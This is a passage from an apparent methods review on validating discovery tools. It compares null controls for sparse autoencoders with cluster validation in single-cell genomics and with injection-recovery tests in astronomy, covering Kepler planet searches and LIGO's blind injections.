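Neither the probing score nor the interpretability score detected the shuffling, because both depend only on when latents are active. They can support the claim that a latent detects a concept, but not that its direction is the one the network uses. Causal editing is the best of the three scores for testing that second claim.

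The random SAE's 0.744 is close to the 0.731 that the Frozen Encoder reached in the other study, although the SAEs and test settings differed. It is also compatible with probing's good correlation with ground truth, because a score can rank trained SAEs in roughly the right order and still be high enough to look like success for a random one. The original SAE beat guessing by 0.358 and the random SAE by 0.244, which is 68% as much. A reader who saw only the original SAE's 0.858 would credit training with about three times as much as it contributed.

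### A minimum set of controls

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three partly frozen SAEs alongside any new design, with the same data and settings, and comparing the gaps separately for each score. The other experiments suggest some additions:

| Control | When to use it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Random SAE of the same size and sparsity, and the three partly frozen ones | Always | The real SAE scores clearly higher |
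| Shuffled labels, with the whole selection of latents repeated | Whenever labels help choose latents | The held-out score falls to chance |
| Same network with random weights | The claim is about what the network learned | The score falls sharply |
| Shuffled decoder | The claim is about the latents' directions | The score falls sharply |
| Perfect dictionary on generated data | The score can run without a real network | It ranks first |
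| Several reruns and several training runs | Always | The gaps exceed the variation between runs |

Every control has to go through the same steps as the real tool. If the validator tries ten SAEs and picks the best latent from each, it has to do the same with ten random SAEs. The control should also differ from the real tool only in the part being tested. For example, an untrained network could score badly just because its activations are much smaller, so Heap and colleagues matched the mean and variance of their random weights to those of the trained weights.

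Validators should publish the control's score next to the tool's, separately for common and rare concepts, because an SAE can beat its random control on average while doing no better on the rare ones. If a broken tool scores within the noise of the real one, validators should stop using that score to support claims about the real tool. The real tool may still have found something, but showing that will take a different test.

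## How genomics checks groups that no one has labelled

Biologists have long had to validate clustering, a tool they use to discover groups of cells. Nearly all the cells in a body contain the same genes, but each cell type uses a different selection of them, and a cell makes RNA copies of the genes it uses. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies and produces a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. The table does not record the cells' types.

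Biologists look for cell types by clustering cells with similar gene activity. They then find each cluster's marker genes, which are much more active in that cluster than in the others, and name the cluster after the known type that uses those genes. A cluster whose marker genes fit no known type could be a new type, or it could be half of an ordinary population that the algorithm has split.

### The adjusted Rand index

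When labels exist, researchers usually compare them with the clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which Hubert and Arabie introduced in 1985. It counts pairs of cells, so nobody has to decide which cluster goes with which label. Let $T$ be the number of pairs, $L$ the number that share a label, $C$ the number that share a cluster, and $a$ the number that share both. If the clusters had nothing to do with the labels, $a$ would be about $LC/T$. The index measures how far $a$ exceeds this:

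$$\text{ARI} = \frac{a - LC/T}{\tfrac12(L + C) - LC/T}$$

Suppose an algorithm sorts three T cells and three B cells into two clusters, putting two of the T cells in the first and the remaining four cells in the second. Six cells form 15 pairs, of which 6 share a label and 7 share a cluster. Four pairs share both, while chance would give 6 × 7/15 = 2.8. The index is therefore (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32, where 6.5 is the average of 6 and 7. This is lower than the raw agreement of 10 in 15 pairs because much of that agreement would happen by chance.

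Large groups contain most of the pairs, so rare types hardly affect the index. In a dataset of 1,000 cells, with 500 of one type, 490 of another and 10 of a rare third, an algorithm that lumps the rare cells in with the 490 still scores 0.98. If the dataset instead has two labelled types of 500 cells each, an algorithm that splits one of them into two real but unlabelled subtypes of 250 scores 0.75. *SUMA*, which trains a model to choose clustering settings, accepts only scores above 0.8 and drops datasets in which no setting reaches that level. It would therefore accept the clustering that misses the rare type and reject the one that finds the unlabelled subtypes.

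### Labels that came from clustering

Cell-type labels have a further weakness that labels for chess positions do not. Leary, Xu and colleagues write in *Sub-Cluster Identification through Semi-Supervised Optimization* that biologists commonly produce these labels by clustering cells and examining the genes specific to each cluster. Small changes in the settings can greatly alter which cell types they find. A high score against these labels therefore shows that a new clustering algorithm agrees with an older one and with the people who named that algorithm's clusters. If the older algorithm missed a cell type, the labels omit it, and the new algorithm loses points for finding it.

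*An information-theoretic approach to single cell sequencing analysis* used three datasets, one labelled by the cells' genotypes, one by the proteins on their surfaces, and one by unsupervised clustering. In all three, the labels explained more of the variation in gene activity than random relabellings did. This is very weak evidence that the groups found by clustering are real, because clustering algorithms are designed to find groups that explain the variation. Labels made this way would beat random ones even in a single uniform population.

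Other labels come from comparing cells with a list of known types. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* uses 68,000 blood cells and treats their labels as ground truth. Those labels came from matching each cell to reference profiles of 11 known types, so they could not include a twelfth. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* relies on experts' annotations of 500,000 cells from 24 tissues and organs. The experts applied their labels consistently across tissues, which helps with comparisons, but the labels can still omit a type.

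### Checking clusters against an independent measurement

Labels from genotypes or surface proteins avoid circularity because they don't come from the RNA counts. Researchers can mix cell lines, which are populations grown from known sources, and tell the cells apart by differences in their DNA. They can also sort cells by surface protein before sequencing them. But researchers still choose which lines to mix or which proteins to sort by, so the labels, though independent of the algorithm, don't cover cell types that nobody listed.

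Biologists can also check groups without a list of known types by making two measurements of the same cell and using one to check the other. *Single nucleus multi-omics identifies human cortical cell regulatory genome diversity* did this with 3,898 neurons. It clustered them by DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes a cell uses, and then tested how well each cluster's average RNA profile predicted the profiles of individual cells. On the cells used to calculate the averages, the error kept falling as the number of clusters grew. On held-out cells, it fell and then rose, because the finest clusters reflected differences in methylation that the RNA did not share. The number of clusters with the lowest error on held-out cells is the number that both measurements support.

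However, the same fault can affect two measurements. Many sequencing machines isolate cells in droplets, and a droplet containing two cells produces a blend of their profiles. These droplets can form a cluster that matches no known type. *GMM-Demux* describes a way to detect such a cluster when researchers give each sample a molecular barcode before pooling the cells. If $M$ samples contribute equally, two random cells come from different samples with probability $1 - 1/M$. *GMM-Demux* therefore calculates that, with four samples, about 75% of the droplets in a cluster made of pairs should carry more than one barcode. A cluster of single cells should have very few such droplets. Chung (2020), in *Statistical significance of cluster membership for unsupervised evaluation of cell identities*, instead tested how well each cell fits its cluster. In a mixture of two human cell lines, this test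 identified most of the droplets with more than one cell without using any labels.

### Simulated cells and hidden types

Simulated counts give biologists a ground truth, as generated activations do for SAE researchers. *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data* compares its clustering method with 15 others on 230 simulated datasets and only five real ones.

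Simulation can show what a check on real data would miss. *scICER* looks for clusters that stay the same when the algorithm is rerun. In one simulated dataset it found 10 stable clusters, but the known labels showed that some of them combined several subtypes of T cell. As with Regnault's thermometers, repeated runs can agree on an incomplete answer. Clustering the combined groups again raised the total to 12, and the same procedure raised the number of clusters from 6 to 7 in a mixture of real blood cells.

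Researchers can also take a labelled dataset and treat some of its types as unknown. Senoussi, Artières and Villoutreix (2024), in *Hierarchical novel class discovery for single-cell transcriptomic profiles*, hid 10%, 25% or 50% of the types in three simulated and two real datasets. With half the types hidden in the real data, a standard clustering method put about 50% of the test cells in the right group, under the best possible matching of clusters to types. Results varied widely when only two or three types were hidden, because a random draw could pick types that were nearly identical or very different. The study's five repetitions were too few to average out this variation. A validator who cares about rare types should choose them deliberately and report results for each one.

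The test was also easier than a real search, because the methods were given the number of hidden types. Some were also given each hidden type's place in the tree of cell development.

Even when an algorithm separates a hidden cell type, someone has to recognise it. *AnnoGCD* treated 11 cell types in one dataset as unknown and tried to name the resulting clusters automatically, using a database of marker genes. This worked for six of the 11, and the researchers named the others by inspecting their genes. A type new to biology would have no entry in the database. The automatic step therefore tests whether a tool can name unannotated cells of a familiar type, which is easier than recognising a new type.

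### Double dipping

Without labels, biologists can check whether two clusters really differ by running a statistical test on each gene. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the gene were equally active in both clusters. But the algorithm already used the same counts to form clusters that differ. Researchers call this reuse of the data *double dipping*.

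Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, demonstrated the problem with 500 simulated cells and five genes. Every count came from the same distribution, with an average of 5, so there was only one type of cell. They split the cells into two clusters with k-means and tested each gene for a difference between the clusters, and all five p-values were small.

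Suppose, for example, that one gene's activity is normally distributed across 500 cells of the same type, and the algorithm splits the cells at the average. The mean of the upper half is then 1.6 standard deviations above the mean of the lower half. An ordinary t-test comparing the halves gives a value of about 30, and anything above 2 usually counts as significant. With more cells the value would be even higher, although the cells are all of one type.

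Neufeld and colleagues found double dipping in the tutorials of two widely used packages, Seurat and Monocle3. Methods for finding new cell types can have the same fault. *CASi*, for example, splits the cells assigned to each known type into two clusters and uses a t-test to decide whether one cluster resembles the known type less than the other does. The test uses the same cells that formed the clusters, so it can flag a new type even in a uniform population, although *CASi* requires outside evidence before anyone accepts the result.

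The usual remedy, finding a pattern in one half of the sample and testing it in the other, fails here. Researchers must assign the held-out cells to clusters before testing them, and they can do that only by looking at the gene counts they want to test. SAE users often have an easier task. If they select latents that predict clicks on headlines, they can test those latents on new headlines, because the clicks aren't used to calculate whether a latent is active.

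### Splitting the counts

Neufeld and colleagues proposed splitting each count instead of splitting the cells. In *count splitting*, every RNA copy goes at random into a training table or a test table. If $X$ is the count of one gene in one cell and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a copy goes into the training table, then:

$$X_{\text{train}} \sim \text{Binomial}(X, \varepsilon), \qquad X_{\text{test}} = X - X_{\text{train}}$$

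A count of 8 might become 5 in the training table and 3 in the test table. Both tables contain every cell, so researchers can form clusters with the training table and compare genes between those clusters in the test table. A larger $\varepsilon$ puts more data in the training table, which gives better clusters but leaves less data for the test. Neufeld and colleagues recommend 0.5.

The two tables are independent only if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. Real counts often vary more. If the variance is $1 + r$ times the average, Neufeld and colleagues' formula gives a correlation of $r/(r+2)$ between the tables for an even split. The correlation is 0.05 when $r$ is 0.1, 0.33 when $r$ is 1, and 0.83 when $r$ is 10, where count splitting is hardly better than double dipping. They estimated that $r$ was mostly below 1 in a dataset of developing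 heart cells.

*Data thinning* extends the method to counts with extra variation, but researchers have to supply the amount of variation. In *Running in circles*, Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes the reasoning circular again, because cells of different types vary by different amounts, so an accurate estimate requires knowing the types. They estimated the variation of 8,333 genes in five known types of blood cell and found that the estimates differed between types.

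They also worked out how much a wrong variance estimate matters for normally distributed data. Suppose an algorithm has split one population in two, and the estimated variance is 20% too low. By their formula, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 14% of the time with 100 cells and about 80% of the time with 1,000.

Hivert and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by estimating the variance around each cell from its neighbours. The method worked only when the cell types were more than about ten standard deviations apart, and they point out that clusters that far apart would be in little doubt anyway.

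### Synthetic null data

Another remedy allows double dipping but measures the size of the false differences it produces. *ClusterDE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) generates a synthetic dataset with the same number of cells and the same genes as the real one. The synthetic data preserves each gene's average and variance and the correlations between genes, but has only one cell type. *ClusterDE* runs both datasets through the same clustering and tests, then subtracts each gene's synthetic score from its real score.

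The score is the negative logarithm of the p-value. A p-value of 10⁻¹² would look overwhelming by itself, but if the same gene has a p-value of 10⁻¹¹ in the synthetic data, its base-10 scores are 12 and 11, and the difference is only 1. For genes that do not distinguish real types, positive and negative differences should be equally common. The method therefore uses the number of large negative differences to estimate how many of the large positive ones are false, and sets its threshold accordingly.

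Song and colleagues simulated a single type of T cell, where any reported marker gene is a false discovery, and aimed for a false discovery share of at most 5%. With Seurat's ordinary procedure, the actual share was 100% for all five statistical tests. *ClusterDE* stayed below 5% with three of the tests and reached 16% and 28% with the other two. Count splitting gave 100% and 68% with those two tests.

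They then used real cells as a null control. Each of five datasets contained a single cell line, so there should have been no cell types to find. The older methods, including count splitting, reported thousands of marker genes, often more than half of all genes. *ClusterDE* reported none in 22 of 25 combinations of dataset and test.

Count splitting had passed its own simulations, but those treated genes as independent, and Song and colleagues attribute its failures to correlations between real genes. Simulated data that share a tool's assumptions can hide its faults, as happened here. The methods also test different claims. Suppose the cells in one line vary gradually in how close they are to dividing. Clustering the training table could separate early cells from late ones, and the two groups would also differ in gene expression in the test table. That difference is real, so count splitting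 is correct to detect it. It becomes a false discovery only if someone claims that the two clusters are different cell types.

*ClusterDE* controlled false discoveries best when its null data kept the correlations between genes. When Song and colleagues scrambled each gene's counts separately, they destroyed those correlations and made the synthetic data a poorer imitation of a single cell type. The same problem arises with null controls for SAEs, because scrambling activations too thoroughly makes the control too easy to outperform. Lee et al. (2025), in *ClusterDE*, extend the approach to regions of tissue by generating synthetic data in which gene activity changes smoothly, with no sharp boundaries.

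### Significance tests for clusters

Researchers can test whether a cluster should be separate, instead of testing genes. Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2023), in *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data*, built this test into the clustering algorithm. It uses a statistical model of gene counts to assess whether ordinary variation could have produced a proposed division. They also adapted it to check clusters from any other algorithm. When they applied it to atlases of the human lung and part of the mouse brain, they found several cases where clustering had divided cells too finely. The method also reproduced cell types that experiments had already confirmed.

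*Artificial variables help to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA sequencing* (DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds artificial genes to the data to control for using the same counts both to form clusters and to test them. Both methods can reduce the share of false discoveries, but neither measures the recovery rate, which is the share of real types found. A test strict enough to reject most spurious clusters may also reject a real type with only a few dozen cells.

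### The pulmonary ionocyte

In 2018 two groups used clustering to find a cell type that nobody had described in the airways. Montoro, Haber and colleagues sequenced 7,193 cells from the lining of mouse windpipes and divided them into seven clusters (*A revised airway epithelial hierarchy includes CFTR-expressing ionocytes*, 2018). Six matched known types. The seventh resembled ionocytes, cells that move salts across the skin of frogs and fish.

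The new cells also expressed *Cftr* at high levels. The human version of this gene is faulty in people with cystic fibrosis. The new cells made up only 0.42% of the cells but contained 54.4% of the *Cftr* RNA, while ciliated cells, which were far more common, contained 1.5%. A clustering that merged the new cells with a larger type would have had almost the same adjusted Rand index as one that separated them.

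Montoro and colleagues found the cluster again among 301 cells sequenced with a different technique. They then looked for the cells without clustering. In mice bred so that cells using the gene *Foxi1* glowed green, they counted about 1,000 green cells per windpipe and used antibodies to show that these cells lacked the markers of other types. When they isolated the green cells and measured their RNA by another method, they found that *Cftr* was 192 times as active as in ciliated cells.

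Montoro and colleagues also tested the prediction that if *Foxi1* controls these cells, removing it should remove most of the *Cftr* activity. In tissue from mice without *Foxi1*, *Cftr* activity fell by 87.6% and the mucus became thicker, as it does in animal models of cystic fibrosis. However, the flow of ions through the tissue increased, when it should have fallen with *Cftr*. They noted that mice with faulty *Cftr* show a similar compensating flow.

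Plasschaert, Žilionis and colleagues (2018), in *A single cell atlas of the tracheal epithelium*, found the same cluster among 7,662 mouse cells and among 2,970 cultured human cells. When they increased the activity of the gene, called *FOXI1* in humans, the number of ionocytes rose 23-fold. In cultures from seven donors, the current through the CFTR channel rose with the number of ionocytes (correlation 0.83) but was not significantly correlated with the number of ciliated cells.

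The same clustering produced another unfamiliar group in the human data, but Plasschaert and colleagues left open whether it was a new type of cell or stressed cells of a known type. Its cells had an unusually large share of RNA from mitochondria, which can be a sign of stress. Both groups had distinctive genes, so the researchers treated them differently because of the tests that followed.

*Respiratory epithelial cell types, states and fates* reports that later studies confirmed that pulmonary ionocytes exist, but the claim that they are the main source of CFTR is less well supported. *Next Decade Research in Asthma* describes more sensitive measurements in human airways, in which secretory cells contributed the most CFTR overall and ionocytes contributed the most per cell. Experiments that removed ionocytes have also given conflicting results. *Functional Consequences of CFTR Interactions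 in Cystic Fibrosis* reports that ferret airway cultures without *FOXI1* lost 69% of their CFTR-driven chloride current. *Mucins and CFTR* describes a study in which human cultures depleted of ionocytes lost none of their CFTR-driven chloride secretion. *CFTR-rich ionocytes mediate chloride absorption across airway epithelia* (Lei, Traore and colleagues, 2023) links ionocytes to chloride absorption, which might explain why secretion could continue without them.

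Confirming that a group exists therefore gives only limited support to claims about its function. In the terms used earlier, the ionocyte was an unguessed concept, because biologists knew such cells from frogs and fish and already knew to look for *Foxi1*. An unconceived cell type would have been harder to confirm, because biologists would have had no known gene or related cell on which to base their experiments. The recovery rate also can't be estimated from this discovery, because nobody knows how many equally rare cell types both research teams missed.

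### Sparse autoencoders on protein and genome models

Biologists have begun to apply SAEs to protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of text. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on one such model, ESM-2, and compared the latents with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators annotate the parts of proteins. In the best layers, up to 2,548 latents corresponded closely to annotated concepts, such as sites where proteins bind other molecules. These matches covered up to 143 concepts, so multiple latents must often have matched the same concept.

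This is a rediscovery test, and *InterPLM* includes a null control for it. The latents had higher F1 scores than both ESM-2's individual units and latents from a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, so the matches depend on what the model learned. But a PREreview review of the preprint notes that the SAEs came from a version of ESM-2 with only 8 million parameters. Heap and colleagues found that scores separated trained from random language models better when the models were small, so validators should repeat the control on larger protein models, such as ESMC, which has 6 billion parameters. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), ESMC's SAE has 16,384 latents, and their values for 6.8 billion proteins are public.

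Simon and Zou found that some of the latents' apparent errors were due to annotations missing from Swiss-Prot. Researchers have matched SAE latents from Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA, to genome annotations, which also have gaps.

The other disagreements need independent evidence before anyone concludes that the database is wrong. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) compares latents with more than 20 sources of annotations and checks whether the parts of different proteins that activate a latent have similar shapes. Similar shapes can support a latent that matches no annotation. Adding databases helps less if they copy from one another. The null control has to use the same sources.

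Laboratory experiments provide a more independent test. In a deep mutational scan, researchers make many altered versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* matched latents to annotations, then examined mutations that lowered a latent's activity. Proteins had lost more function in the laboratory when the mutation switched the latent off at more positions. Nobody had used the laboratory results to train the SAE or choose the matches.

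That study used latents with known meanings, but the measurement does not require them. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found latents that help predict a protein's properties but match no known function, and treated them as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. A laboratory could test such a latent by measuring whether the protein loses more function when the positions where the latent is active are mutated than when a similar number of other positions are.

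## How astronomy measures what its searches miss

Biologists don't know how many cell types as rare as the ionocyte they have overlooked. Astronomers face the same problem with planets and colliding black holes, but they can often estimate what share they have missed. In a method called *injection and recovery*, they add artificial signals to real telescope data, run the whole search on the result, and count how many of the artificial signals it finds. Repeating this for many types of signal shows how the recovery rate, which astronomers call completeness, varies by type. The test uses real noise, whereas a generator like SynthSAEBench has to imitate the background as well as the features.

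### Injected planets

The Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars roughly every half hour for four years. A star dims slightly when a planet passes between it and the telescope, and these dips, called transits, recur once per orbit. One program searches each star's brightness record, or light curve, for repeated dips whose combined strength is at least 7.1 times the noise. Another program, the Robovetter, then accepts each detection as a planet candidate or rejects it. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) describes the final catalogue, which contains 4,034 candidates.

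Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, measured the search's completeness by adding one artificial planet to the data for each of 146,295 stars. They added the signals to the pixels before the software turned them into light curves, so every later step could distort an artificial signal as it would a real one. For most stars, they spread the orbital periods evenly between 0.5 and 500 days. They chose the planets' sizes so that the signals ranged from undetectable to obvious.

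The search found 45,281 of the planets, or 31%. The overall rate means little, because the researchers deliberately made many signals too weak to detect, to see how recovery falls near the threshold. Among strong signals with at least four transits, the search found about 95% at periods of up to 300 days and 87 to 91% at the longest periods. Among stars with little correlated noise, it found about 96% of strong signals from stars like the Sun and 92% from cooler ones. For hotter stars it recovered only 166 planets, which Christiansen and colleagues considered too few for a robust estimate.

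Injecting signals at the pixel level takes so much computing that each star got only one simulated planet, so the results are averages over many stars. In a separate experiment, researchers injected about 600,000 signals into the finished light curves of each of about 100 stars. This showed how individual stars differ from the average, but not how much signal the earlier processing had lost. Completeness also varied considerably between software versions, so a completeness map made for one version does not apply to another.

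A planet that the search finds can still be missing from the catalogue if the Robovetter rejects it. Thompson and colleagues ran the Robovetter on the injected planets that the search had found, and it accepted 85.2%. For weak signals from Sun-like stars, with periods of 200 to 500 days, it accepted 76.7%. These periods matter most to astronomers looking for planets like Earth. The two rates multiply, so if the search finds half of the planets of some type and the Robovetter accepts 76.7% of those, the catalogue contains 38% of the planets of that type.

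Thompson and colleagues also ran, in effect, a rediscovery test. The Robovetter accepted 98% of 2,279 planets that astronomers had already confirmed, rejecting 44. This figure is far above the 76.7% for weak signals with long periods because confirmed planets are mostly the ones that were easier to detect.

### Inverted and scrambled light curves

To measure how many of the candidates are false, which injected planets do not show, Thompson and colleagues needed data with realistic noise and no planets. They made some by turning the light curves upside down, so that transits became peaks, which the search ignores. They also rearranged the data, putting the fourth year first, then the third, the second and the first. This breaks the regular spacing of a planet's transits but leaves the noise within each year intact.

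Inversion and scrambling each miss some of the noise. Inversion does not reproduce the false transits caused when a cosmic ray suddenly reduces a pixel's sensitivity, because the drop in brightness becomes a jump in the inverted light curve. Scrambling does not reproduce well the faults that repeat once per orbit of the telescope. Kepler rolled about every 90 days, which could move a star onto the same noisy detector once every 372 days and create a false planet signal with that period.

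The researchers also removed stars with known planets or eclipsing companion stars from these controls. An inverted eclipse has an unusual shape that the Robovetter easily rejects, so including those stars would have overstated its performance.

Every detection in the remaining data is a false alarm. If the Robovetter rejects a share $E$ of them, the reliability of the real catalogue, the share of candidates that are not false alarms, is:

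$$R = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{rejected}}}{N_{\text{accepted}}} \cdot \frac{1 - E}{E}$$

Suppose the Robovetter rejects 5,000 detections from the real data and accepts 100, and $E$ is 98.8%. If the 5,000 are 98.8% of all the false alarms, about 61 others were accepted, so only 39 of the 100 candidates are planets. Even a very good filter produces a list made up mostly of false alarms when false alarms greatly outnumber planets in the data.

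The actual figures for weak signals with long periods, across all types of star, are similar:

| Data used to simulate false alarms | False alarms rejected | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 98.5% | 24% |
| Scrambled | 99.1% | 51% |
| Both | 98.8% | about 37% |

A difference of 0.6 percentage points in the rejection rate doubles the estimated reliability. Thompson and colleagues think the true value probably lies between the two estimates. The combined data give a reliability of about 50% around Sun-like stars, so the false discovery share is also about 50%. Reliability is above 98% at periods below 100 days, across all signal strengths. These figures cover only false detections from noise and the star's own variability, not those from pairs of stars whose eclipses look like a passing planet.

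*A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) explains that false alarms and real detections get overlapping values on many of the Robovetter's tests, particularly when signals are weak and periods are long. It also notes that the Kepler team used the same inverted and scrambled data to tune the tests' thresholds and then to measure reliability, so the reliability estimates may be somewhat too high. The team made two more scrambled versions after finishing its analysis, which could be used to check reliability on data that played no part in the tuning.

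### Checking the corrections

To estimate how many planets there are, including the missed ones, astronomers multiply the number of candidates by reliability and divide by completeness. With 100 candidates, 50% reliability and 38% completeness, the estimate is about 130 planets.

Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates*, found a way to test such corrections without knowing the true number of planets. They made four catalogues from the same detections by changing the Robovetter's thresholds. A strict catalogue misses more planets and a lenient one includes more noise, but the number of planets in the sky stays the same, so a good method should give the same estimate from all four.

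Bryson and colleagues estimated how many planets each star has, on average, with 0.75 to 2.5 times Earth's radius and orbital periods of 50 to 400 days. Their estimates ranged from 0.53 to 0.94 when they corrected only for completeness, and from 0.42 to 0.49 when they also corrected for reliability. For some other ranges of size and period, the estimates without the reliability correction differed by more than a factor of three. They take the agreement among the fully corrected estimates as strong evidence that the inverted and scrambled data resemble the real false alarms.

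This check would work for any discovery tool with an adjustable threshold. It has the same weakness as Regnault's comparison of thermometers, because an error that affects all four catalogues equally would not show up.

### The blind injection of 2010

Kepler's injections tested software, but in 2010 the scientists running the gravitational-wave detectors LIGO and Virgo used an injection to test their analysts as well. A gravitational wave slightly changes the distances between a detector's mirrors, so on 16 September the analysts' colleagues moved the mirrors to imitate a wave from two merging stars or black holes. The analysts knew that such a test might happen, but not when, or whether any particular signal was artificial.

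The search found the signal in both LIGO detectors. The analysts then estimated how often noise would produce something as strong (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011, *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*). They shifted one detector's data in time by more than a wave needs to travel between the sites, so any remaining coincidence was accidental. With a hundred shifts, they could establish only that the rate was below one in 23 years. They then shifted four months of data by every possible multiple of five seconds, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of data.

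Five accidental coincidences were at least as strong as the candidate, a rate of one in 40,000 years. The candidate could have appeared in any of six categories of mass and detector combination, so the analysts multiplied the rate by six, to about one in 7,000 years. All five coincidences paired the candidate's signal at Hanford with noise at Livingston. When the analysts left out the eight seconds around the candidate, no coincidence was as strong. The candidate had therefore contaminated the null control, and the analysts had to decide whether to include it in their estimate.

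The analysts also checked seismometers, magnetometers and other sensors, and found no disturbance that could explain the signal. A loud burst of noise had occurred at Livingston nine seconds before the signal ended. They removed the noise, repeated the analysis and concluded that it was unrelated to the signal. They learned that the signal was artificial only after they had finished.

Because the injection was not announced in advance, the analysts had to decide whether to believe the signal. The blind test showed whether they would throw away a good signal because of nearby noise, and whether they could agree that the evidence was strong enough. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes an earlier challenge in which the search detected an injected signal, but an automatic rule flagged the data because of seismic noise at Livingston.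 The analysts concluded that, had it not been an injection, they would probably have ruled out the seismic activity and pursued the candidate, so their judgement could have rescued a signal that the rule would have discarded. Another injection in that challenge was of a type the search did not target, and the search did not identify it as significant.

One blind injection cannot measure a recovery rate. Abadie and colleagues measured that rate separately, by adding large numbers of simulated signals in software. Blind tests are also laborious. The review *Gravitational Waves* (2012) describes the time and effort spent on analysis and writing for this one as extreme.

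The injected signal was faulty. *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals* (2013) reports that it had the wrong sign at both LIGO sites, which made it inconsistent with the signal at Virgo, and that a software bug had set part of the waveform to zero. These faults did not prevent detection, but they made it harder to work out what the source was. Researchers who plant hidden behaviours in language models likewise need to check what they have planted before they blame a tool for describing it wrongly.

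### Searching for bursts of any shape

The 2010 search compared the data with waveforms that physicists had calculated in advance. A burst search instead looks for short signals without a predicted waveform. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions*, describe one that looks for extra power at the same time in both LIGO detectors and works out the wave that would best explain it. If $E_c$ is the energy that the two detectors share and $E_n$ is what remains after subtracting the reconstructed wave, the search calculates:

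$$c = \frac{E_c}{E_c + E_n}$$

A real wave should reach both detectors with nearly the same shape, so $c$ should be close to 1. Unrelated noise leaves a large remainder. The search keeps events with $c$ above 0.7 and ranks them by a combination of $c$ and $E_c$.

On 14 September 2015, this search reported the first gravitational wave ever detected, three minutes after it arrived. Another burst search found it independently within hours. The reconstructed frequency rose over time, as physicists expect when two black holes spiral together. Besides giving an early alert, the burst searches recovered the wave's shape without using general relativity, and the shape agreed with calculations from that theory.

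To estimate the false alarm rate, Abbott and colleagues used more than 1.6 million time shifts to turn 16 days of data into the equivalent of 67,400 years. They sorted events into three classes, including one for signals with rising frequency. No accidental event in that class was as strong as the real one, so they put the rate below one in 22,500 years after allowing for the three classes. Without a separate class for rising signals, four accidental events were stronger than the real one, and the estimate rose to one in 8,400 years. Some knowledge of the expected shape therefore helped even this search, and an equally strong wave of an unfamiliar shape would have been less convincing.

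Time shifts can measure false alarms without any example of a real signal, so this part of the validation also covers waves nobody has imagined. Measuring recovery still requires simulated signals. Abbott and colleagues report the burst searches' sensitivity only for merging black holes. The searches could detect pairs of equal mass at average distances of 700 to 800 megaparsecs, or about 2.5 billion light years, with a threshold of one false alarm per thousand years. We can't tell from these distances how far away the searches could detect an exploding star, which the paper also lists as a possible source. Abbott and colleagues cite earlier tests with a wider range of signal shapes, but those tests also cover only shapes that someone chose.

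### Searches for objects nobody expected

Other astronomers search for anything unusual. Crawford, Norris and Polsterer argue in *WTF?* (2016) that most major discoveries in astronomy were unplanned, and that astronomers could miss new ones because surveys now produce too much data for people to inspect. Researchers usually judge these searches by looking at the objects an algorithm ranks as strangest. This shows how many of those objects are worth finding, but not how many others the algorithm missed.

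Baron and Poznanski (2016), in *The weirdest SDSS galaxies*, searched the spectra of 2,355,926 galaxies, each with brightness values at 15,700 wavelengths. They made a synthetic dataset by drawing the value at each wavelength separately from the real data, which destroyed the relationships between wavelengths. Then they trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to distinguish real spectra from synthetic ones. Each tree sorts a spectrum into one of many end points. The distance between two galaxies is:

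$$D = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{same}}}{N_{\text{real}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{real}}$ is the number of trees that classify both galaxies as real, and $N_{\text{same}}$ is the number of those trees that also put them at the same end point. A galaxy's weirdness is its average distance from the others.

Baron and Poznanski examined the 400 weirdest galaxies. Instrument problems explained only ten (2.5%). The rest included gravitational lenses, galaxies with exploding stars and galaxies with unusual gas motions. Earlier searches, each designed for one class of object, had reported only a fraction of these, although astronomers had studied the data thoroughly. But the lenses and exploding stars belong to known types, so in the terms used earlier they were unannotated rather than unconceived.

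The 2.5% artefact share is encouraging, but it could be higher on a new survey. Baron and Poznanski removed the spectra with the most bad pixels beforehand, and they made two choices in the algorithm's design partly because these improved the quality of the outliers. They also have no estimate of how many strange galaxies ranked below the top 400. They could get one by altering ordinary spectra, for example by adding a bright line at an unexpected wavelength, and checking where the altered galaxies rank.

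The radio survey EMU raises the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data* (2016), it should detect about 70 million galaxies, compared with 2.5 million in all earlier radio astronomy. According to the paper *EMU* (2011), a class of objects could remain undiscovered for decades because it happens not to meet any astronomer's selection criteria. Ray Norris and colleagues therefore started a project to assign every object to a known class where possible and examine the rest.

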